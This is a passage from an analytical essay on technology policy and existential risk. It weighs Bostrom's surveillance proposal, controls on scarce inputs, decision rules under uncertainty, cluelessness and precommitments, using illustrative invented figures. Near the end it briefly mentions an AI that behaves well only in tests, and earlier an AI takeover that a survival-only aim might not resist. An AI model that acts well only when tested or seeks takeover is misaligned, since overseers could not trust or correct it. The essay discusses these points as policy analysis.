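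The regime's own risk may arise mostly at the start, or it may build up for as long as the regime lasts. If the risk builds up steadily, the limit is 0.15 percentage points a year, however long the regime lasts. If it arises mostly at the start, a short period of danger justifies much less risk. For a danger that will last only 20 years, the limit on q falls from 14 percent to 3 percent.

Estimating q is even harder than estimating the hazard rate, because no government has ever controlled the whole world.

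### How a surveillance state could become permanent

Foreign armies have helped end past tyrannies, defeating Nazi Germany and driving the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia. A world government would face no foreign armies, and universal surveillance would make it much harder for opponents to organise. Bostrom himself warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the government might never allow experiments that could reveal a better system.

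*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that Bostrom's plan would probably increase existential risk. A government has to stay in power to prevent dangerous inventions, so it would also have an incentive to find and suppress its opponents. If 15 percent of humanity resisted and the government killed them, it would have caused the kind of devastation it was meant to prevent. The essay points out that states caused the deadliest man-made disasters, often within their own borders. For example, the Khmer Rouge executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population.

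This history shows that states can kill on an enormous scale, but not that a tyranny could last for ever. If a world government had a 1 percent chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in 23,000. Such a government could do terrible harm without permanently ending humanity's prospects. But new technology could bring that yearly chance close to zero. Past dictators needed large numbers of loyal police and soldiers, who sometimes changed sides, and AI could do much of their work.

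One response is to wait until a black ball appears before building such a system. Bostrom doubts this would work, because a blogger might explain how to misuse a scientific result within days of its publication, whereas the surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. The system could require permission from several independent parties and hide people's identities until an investigation needed them, but he doesn't say how likely such safeguards are to work.

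Bostrom adds that a careful project in calm times might make tyranny less likely by preventing a cruder project in a crisis. In the example, if there were a 5 percent chance that governments would otherwise build a permanent tyranny in a panic, on top of the 0.2 percent hazard rate, the limit on q would rise from 14 to 18 percent.

There is some evidence about what governments do in a panic. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, note that the United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that its provisions still broadly underpin American surveillance. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since governments that were coping badly may have used more of them.

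This record supports Bostrom's view that a crisis is a bad time to design a surveillance system. It also makes his standby system look less safe, because the next crisis would give a government an excuse to switch it on.

### Concentrating a technology in a few hands

Restricting a technology can concentrate power even without surveillance, because somebody usually keeps the technology. Cremer and Kemp report that the American president alone can order a nuclear attack, an arrangement the scholar Elaine Scarry calls a "thermonuclear monarchy". During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, according to a note in Bostrom's paper. Restrictions have apparently kept nuclear weapons away from terrorists, but they can't guarantee who will control the governments that have these weapons.

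The danger of restricting a technology depends on whether those who hold it can restrain one another. If a hundred laboratories have a lethal virus, ninety-nine of them can't protect the world from the hundredth, so it is safer for fewer to have it. If several governments or companies have powerful AI, they may be able to stop any one of them from using it to seize control. Confining AI to a single project removes this check, which is one reason Buterin insists on decentralised defences.

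For example, suppose five AI projects each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by accident. Allowing only one of them to continue lowers the combined accident risk from 9.6 percent to 2 percent. But if this restriction also creates a chance of more than about 8 percent that whoever controls the remaining project permanently seizes power, it raises the total existential risk, and a regulator who looked only at accidents would miss the increase.

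### Stagnation and the loss of protection

A general attempt to halt technological progress could be dangerous whether or not it succeeded. In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) expects that even a great effort to do so would fail. He warns that the resulting disruption or conflict could easily increase existential risk overall, and so could "unilateral relinquishment", in which some countries give up a technology and others don't. Governments that tried to impose a halt would therefore risk war without knowing the size of the dangers they were trying to avoid.

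A successful halt would also stop people from developing protective technologies. Suppose that without restrictions the world would face a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year for a century, after which new protections would make it safe. A regime that cut the hazard rate to 0.05 percent a year but delayed the protections would reduce cumulative risk only if the protections arrived within 400 years. If the regime also had a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, they would have to arrive within about 190 years. Under a weaker regime that cut the rate only to 0.15 percent, they would have to arrive within 133 years, even if the regime created no risk of its own.

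An effective restriction can therefore be worthwhile even if it delays protective technologies for a long time, but not if it delays them forever. At a risk of 0.05 percent a year, a permanently stagnant world has an even chance of surviving about 1,400 years. Stagnation might also be hard to end. A world government that banned a field of research would have no successful rivals to show it what it was giving up, and its officials might lose power if they lifted the ban.

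### Whether liberty produces the defences

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a free society can protect itself by inventing an "antidote" to each dangerous technology. Bioterrorism, for example, might become much less dangerous if people had cheap vaccines and better protective equipment. The more inventors are working at once, the more likely an antidote is to arrive before the danger or at the same time. If the danger arrives first, faster progress also shortens the period of vulnerability.

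The first effect is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its only antidote, and that humanity survives unless the black ball comes first. The chance of survival is 50 percent if people draw one ball at a time and 55.6 percent if they draw two at a time. Drawing all ten at once makes survival certain, but only if the antidote works immediately, and a vaccine, for example, has to be manufactured and distributed before it protects anyone.

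The argument also assumes that every danger has an antidote, which the essay bases on the premise that a technologically mature world would be stable. Bostrom leaves open the possibility that destruction has the advantage even at technological maturity, in which case faster progress would not end the vulnerability. A commenter on the essay raised a related objection, that mass surveillance might still be necessary to stop people from using a black ball.

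The essay's criticism of regulation is stronger. If regulators can't tell dangerous technologies from protective ones, broad restrictions will hold back both. Rules may also bind the wrong people. For example, lasers could make it cheaper to enrich uranium for both power stations and bombs. If the United States or the United Nations banned laser enrichment, companies such as GE and Hitachi would probably obey, while North Korea and Iran might not. The ban would then stop the peaceful uses without preventing the most dangerous ones.

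Bostrom would still discourage research on laser enrichment, because he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could compensate for easier access to bombs. Whether he is right depends on how the method would spread. The ban would slow North Korea if it would learn the method mainly by copying companies elsewhere, but would achieve little if North Korea could develop it alone.

### Who decides, and whether invention is inevitable

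Cremer and Kemp say that the study of existential risk relies too heavily on a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group with unusual beliefs about the future. They want wider public deliberation before anyone treats the dangers of Bostrom's surveillance state as acceptable, because some people would welcome such a state while others would be appalled by it.

People have to agree on what counts as a permanent catastrophe before they can estimate q for the break-even calculation. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of peaceful and equal life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. To someone who finds such a future acceptable, a regime that risks stagnation looks safer than it does to Bostrom. Someone who gives more weight to political freedom may think the same regime much more dangerous, because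 they would count even a mild surveillance state as a catastrophe if it were permanent.

Public deliberation might also expose risks that a regime's designers had overlooked or had reason to play down. But it would not guarantee caution, because frightened majorities can support harsh measures. Bostrom expects they would do so if a few cities were destroyed.

Cremer and Kemp also criticise technological determinism, the belief that every important technology will inevitably be built. They find this assumption in much of the work on existential risk, including Bostrom's, and think it leads researchers to dismiss bans too quickly. If people can choose not to develop a technology that appears catastrophic, there is less need to monitor everyone in case someone uses it.

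Their example is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of such methods, and they think it discouraged further research. The case shows that states can give up a military technology without a world government. But weather modification had not proved decisive in war, so states gave up much less than they would by abandoning advanced AI.

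Bostrom's position is less deterministic than this criticism suggests, since he advocates differential technology development and thinks forgoing particularly dangerous research can make sense. Cremer and Kemp reply that it isn't clear why adjusting the speeds of many connected technologies would be easier than banning a few. A ban also has the advantage that people can see what it forbids.

### Controlling scarce inputs

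Many restrictions require no surveillance of the general public. For example, governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. When Bostrom was writing his paper, 73 years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knew no terrorist group had ever had one.

He suggests similar measures for biotechnology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Suppliers could check their customers' identities, and laboratories could track dangerous materials and screen staff for certain jobs. These measures would concentrate some power in the approved companies, but a DNA supplier would be poorly placed to take over the world.

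Such measures raise the standard a surveillance regime has to meet. Suppose input controls would cut the hazard rate from 0.2 to 0.15 percent a year with almost no risk of their own. The probability of avoiding catastrophe for a century would then rise from 81.9 to 86.1 percent. A regime that cut the hazard rate to 0.05 percent would be better than input controls only if q were below 9.5 percent, whereas it would be better than doing nothing if q were below 14 percent. If input controls halved the original hazard rate, q would have to be below about 5 percent for the regime to be better.

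Input controls fail when the ingredients are already widely available, as in Bostrom's example of glass, metal and batteries. They also weaken as technology makes scarce inputs easier to produce, as laser enrichment could for enriched uranium and cheap synthesis machines could for DNA. DNA synthesis is much easier to control while a few companies do most of it than it would be if thousands of laboratories had their own machines.

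## How to choose when the best policy cannot be calculated

Controls on DNA synthesis cost fairly little and would help under many assumptions about the danger. An overall technology policy is harder to choose, because the best policy under one set of assumptions can be the worst under another. Governments can't avoid the choice by waiting to learn which assumptions are right, because waiting keeps current policy in place, and that may be a bad option.

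### Three policies in three possible worlds

Suppose a government can accelerate technology in general, steer it by promoting protective technologies and delaying a few dangerous ones, or pause the most advanced work for a long time. It doesn't know whether most of the danger is state risk, whether most of it is transition risk that safety research can reduce, or whether rivals will keep developing technology regardless of its choice. The first three rows of the table give invented probabilities of survival, and the other rows are calculated from them.

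| | Accelerate | Steer toward protection | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risk dominates | 85% | 80% | 65% |
| Transition risk dominates and safety research works | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| Rivals continue | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| Average with equal weights | 66.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |
| Average with 80% weight on state risk | 79.5% | 77.5% | 65.0% |
| Average with 80% weight on transition risk | 58.5% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
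| Worst case | 55% | 65% | 50% |
| Largest regret | 25 points | 10 points | 20 points |

The usual way to decide under uncertainty is to choose the policy with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If all that matters is whether humanity avoids existential catastrophe, this is the same as maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome.

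Steering is best if the three worlds are given equal weight. If a government favours one world and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two, it should accelerate once it is more than two-thirds confident that state risk dominates, and pause once it is more than 60 percent confident that transition risk dominates. People who disagree as much as the forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could easily be on opposite sides of these thresholds.

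Steering has the highest average under equal weights because of the figures chosen for it. It comes first in one world and a fairly close second in the other two, and compromises tend to do this in invented examples. If each of its figures were ten points lower, its average would be 61.7 percent, the worst of the three policies. The original figures are based on the assumption that officials can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, but nobody has shown that they can do this reliably for new technologies.

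### Rules that need no probabilities

A government that distrusts its probabilities could use maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. Steering is again the best choice, because its lowest figure is 65 percent.

Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy available in the same world. If transition risk dominates, for example, acceleration gives a 55 percent chance of survival and a pause gives 80 percent, so acceleration's regret is 25 percentage points. Steering is also the choice under this rule, because its regret is never more than ten points.

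Both rules still require guesswork, because their results depend on which worlds and policies are included in the table. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a fourth world, in which officials promote a dangerous technology by mistake. The probability of survival there is 60 percent with acceleration, 45 percent with steering and 55 percent with a pause. Maximin now favours acceleration. If the original worlds are equally likely, the expected value of steering falls only from 71.7 to 71.4 percent.

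Adding a policy that nobody would choose can change which policy minimax regret selects. For example, a worldwide surveillance regime might give a 95 percent chance of survival if transition risk dominates, but only 30 percent in each of the other original worlds. Steering would then fall 25 percentage points short of the best policy in the transition-risk world. The largest regret of a pause would still be 20 points, so the rule would switch from steering to a pause.

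Maximin leads to even stranger choices when people apply it to outcomes instead of probabilities. Humanity could die out under any policy, so every policy has the same worst outcome. Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that people who followed maximin would assume extinction was coming and choose whatever was most enjoyable.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on the environment, gives a weak form, which says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is a reply to people who want proof of danger before they act. It doesn't help much in choosing among the three policies in the table, because supporters of each can claim to be preventing irreversible damage.

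A strong form of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to do something that might be very harmful to show first that it is safe. No policy in the table passes this test, since even the best result leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong principle has this problem in general, because it forbids regulation as well as the activities that regulators want to stop.

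People usually avoid the problem by applying the principle only to new technology and treating inaction as safe. They would then choose the long pause, which is the worst policy in two of the three worlds. The strong principle is much more reasonable when inaction is nearly safe. For example, not creating mirror bacteria is nearly safe because the bacteria would remove almost none of the danger humanity faces.

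### Keeping options open

Governments could also prefer policies that they can reverse, and wait for better information before doing anything permanent. If the government in the example could find out which world it was in before choosing, its average chance of survival would be 76.7 percent, five percentage points higher than with steering. Waiting to find out is therefore worthwhile if the delay lowers the chance of survival by less than five points.

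This assumes that all three policies are still available and just as good after the wait. If rivals use the time to get ahead, the government may lose the options it was trying to keep. A pause is also reversible only if somebody is willing and able to end it.

Some people also argue for preventing extinction because it keeps options open. They aren't sure that humanity's future will be good, but think later generations should be able to decide whether to continue, whereas an extinct species can't. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* raises a related objection, that people in a very bad future would probably lack the ability or motivation to reflect carefully on that decision. The same problem affects technology policy if a restriction could lead to tyranny, because the rulers may not want to reconsider the restriction.

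Governments can reduce this danger by making restrictions expire unless they are renewed. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recommends expiry clauses for major international laws and treaties, as well as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. An expiry date helps as long as the people voting on renewal are free to refuse, but it gives little protection against a government that can ignore its own laws.

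### Whether survival is all that matters

The rules above compare policies only by their chances of avoiding catastrophe. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that even people who care mainly about the long-term future should not compare policies this way, because some futures that avoid catastrophe are much better than others.

Its example is a world where small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced biological weapons. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero. It would also permanently make society more authoritarian and less diverse, which would reduce the value of the future by 5 percent. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice, even though it would lower the expected value of the future.

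Forethought separates the two effects of an action x with the formula

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids one, and the subscript b stands for doing nothing. If K_b is 1, the world government adds 0.01 by preventing extinction and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse, so its total effect is −0.04.

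Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and examines three arguments for it.

- Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually converge on a nearly ideal form. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out.
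- There might be a limit to how good the future can be, low enough that most surviving civilisations would get close to it. But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad things can get. Even a minuscule chance of suffering on a cosmic scale could then outweigh all the good, and people who accepted this would have a reason to promote extinction.
- The best uses of resources might be over a thousand times better than nearly all the others that are likely, so any future without them would be almost worthless by comparison. Forethought is undecided about this. It points out that different groups might divide up space and use their shares differently, which would allow futures of every value in between.

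Another defence of maxipok is that only an existential catastrophe has lasting effects. Forethought disagrees. It thinks permanent arrangements are at least as likely as extinction this century, because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It adds that if only extinction had lasting effects, the right aim would be to ensure that some civilisation started by humans survives. People with that aim would have no reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI's civilisation would survive even if humanity didn't.

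A comment on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that makes a similar case, replies that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes fails, provided it gives better guidance than the alternatives. This is a fair defence, and one invented example doesn't show that maxipok fails often. But it may fail more often than usual in technology policy, because restraining a technology tends to give somebody more power.

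In the table, steering has a higher average chance of survival than acceleration. If steering required controls that made the future more than about 7 percent worse, acceleration would have the higher expected value. Someone who aims only to avoid existential catastrophe would still choose steering, unless the controls did enough damage to count as a catastrophe. Forethought's argument is therefore a reason to question that aim, but it doesn't show which policy best achieves it.

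### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

Maxipok and Forethought's alternative both require people to predict, at least roughly, what their policies will do. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this is usually impossible. As MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* explain, many important actions and many apparently trivial ones affect which people are born. Those people's actions affect who is born later, and so on. The foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny part of the total.

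In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old woman across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does in life is then partly a result of helping the old woman.

Greaves points out that these hidden effects probably don't cancel out, because a sum of many independent gains and losses tends to drift away from zero. With 10,000 hidden effects, each equally likely to be plus one or minus one, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero, so a foreseeable benefit of one makes almost no difference to whether the overall result is good.

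Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance needn't affect decisions. We have no more reason to think that helping the woman will cause a particular hidden effect than to think that not helping her will. The hidden effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of helping her, even though they will almost certainly be large.

Lenman objects that treating possibilities as equally likely can lead to contradictions. Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a book that is about to come off a shelf. If we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the probability of red is one half, but if we divide them into ten colours, it is one tenth. Greaves replies that treating possibilities as equally likely is much less problematic than Lenman supposes in cases like helping the woman.

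Greaves finds a serious problem, which she calls complex cluelessness, in decisions where people have reasons on both sides and those reasons don't mirror each other. Many technology policies seem to be like this. A pause on AI gives safety researchers more time, but it may also let chips accumulate. Nobody can assume that these effects cancel out, and nobody knows how to weigh them precisely. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

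### Considerations that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni recently argued that, because of unawareness, people can't justify preferring one action to another on the ground that it would do more good for everyone, across all of space and time. As *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* summarises the difficulty, people haven't thought of every possible outcome, they can only roughly describe the ones they have thought of, and something they don't know about might overturn their conclusions.

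DiGiovanni argues against ignoring unknown considerations on the assumption that they are equally likely to favour either side. Discovering a new consideration also changes what we should expect of those still undiscovered, and he sees no reason to think these changes balance exactly. He prefers a range of estimates to a single number. Suppose a government can't narrow the survival probability further than 60 to 80 percent for steering and 55 to 75 percent for a pause, and has no reason to favour any particular pair of figures. Improving steering by one percentage point would not settle the choice, although any improvement would if the two policies had been exactly equal.

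Critics have answered in several ways. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's article, argues that invisible consequences don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value, however much is at stake. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear how well we must understand a decision before we can trust our best guess. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* takes the challenge seriously but recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of estimating the welfare of the whole universe.

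Another reply is that people lose nothing by ignoring cluelessness, because if they are clueless, no policy is better supported than any other. But someone who can't compare the total consequences may still have other reasons to act, such as keeping promises or respecting consent. A government that was clueless about the effects of a surveillance regime would still have to consider whether its citizens wanted one.

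Aiming to minimise existential risk makes the problem smaller, because we only need to compare the chances of catastrophe, not work out whether one child's descendants will be happier than another's. Complex cluelessness remains, since even well-meant safety research can raise risk if it encourages bolder use of a technology. But we are much more ignorant about some policies than others. We know fairly well how an air filter affects the spread of a virus, and much less about how a permanent change in the speed of science would affect humanity's survival.

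### Measures that look good in most models

One response to this uncertainty is to look for robust measures, which do reasonably well under many different assumptions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends research on existential risk, work on AI safety, raising awareness of the dangers, and keeping the peace between countries. It recommends neither speeding up AI nor slowing it down, because either could raise total risk.

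McAleese considers AI safety research unlikely to backfire. This is probably right for much of the research, but the models of risk compensation show how it can backfire. A measure can be robust without being good in every model, so it helps to know in which models it fails.

**Research on the risks** could help a government work out which situation it faces, and usually costs little compared with the policies it informs. But it does harm if people can learn from the findings how to cause a catastrophe. Funding more teams to look for such methods makes publication more likely, because any one team can decide to publish even if the others would not (the unilateralist's curse). Research on how to detect or treat a new disease is safer in this respect than research on how to make one.

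**Better forecasting** is useful only if it is accurate enough to change a decision. Suppose the three worlds in the table are equally likely, and a forecast identifies the right one 80 percent of the time, with errors split equally between the other two. A government that acts on it raises its average chance of survival from 71.7 to 74 percent. A forecast that is right 60 percent of the time does not raise it, because steering is still at least as good as the alternatives whichever world is forecast. Forecasts can also do harm, since rivals in the race that Armstrong and colleagues model may take more risk when they know how capable everyone is.

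**Capacity for coordination** includes inspectors, reliable channels between governments, and agreed ways to verify what companies do. It helps most if rivals would otherwise continue. Suppose it raised the chance of survival in that world from 65 to 75 percent when the government steers. The average over the three worlds would then rise from 71.7 to 75 percent. But the capacity would do more harm than good if it also created more than about a 4.4 percent chance that governments would use it to impose a permanent tyranny or a permanent halt. Checking on a rival seems less dangerous than compelling everyone, although inspectors may need some power to compel before they can check anything.

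Protective technology works well if it protects everyone, but it can fail if one side gets it first and feels free to attack, as might happen with a missile shield or a secret vaccine. Air filters in public buildings around the world would make a biological attack less effective without giving any state an advantage.

### Commitments that tighten when a threshold is crossed

A government or company can also commit in advance to impose specific restrictions if certain evidence of danger appears. For example, it might agree to stop developing a technology if tests show that an untrained person could use it to make a dangerous virus, and to resume only when certain safeguards are in place. People who disagree about how likely the danger is may still accept such a commitment, because those who expect no danger expect the restrictions never to apply. The commitment can also depend on evidence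 that is easier to observe than the estimated danger that a ceiling on risk limits.

The benefit depends on how reliable the evidence is. Suppose the government in the table steers by default but has promised to switch to a long pause if a test gives a warning. The test does so 80 percent of the time if transition risk dominates, and 10 percent of the time in either of the other worlds. The promise raises the average chance of survival from 71.7 to 73.3 percent. If the test gave false alarms more than about 27 percent of the time in those other worlds, the government would do better without the promise.

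The commitment also lowers the worst case from 65 to 63.5 percent, because the government might pause after a false alarm while its rivals continue. A government that used maximin would therefore reject the commitment. Promising to pause only if rivals do the same would remove this objection, but it could mean that nobody pauses when the danger is real.

In a close race, a company may abandon its commitment, because keeping it could hurt the company most just when the evidence crosses the threshold. A company that made the promise alone can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A law or a contract with penalties would be harder to abandon, but also harder to correct if the threshold was set in the wrong place.

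Some dangers, such as mirror bacteria or an AI that behaves well only in tests, may give no usable warning. The threshold then has to come well before the final step, when the evidence of danger is still weak and false alarms are common.
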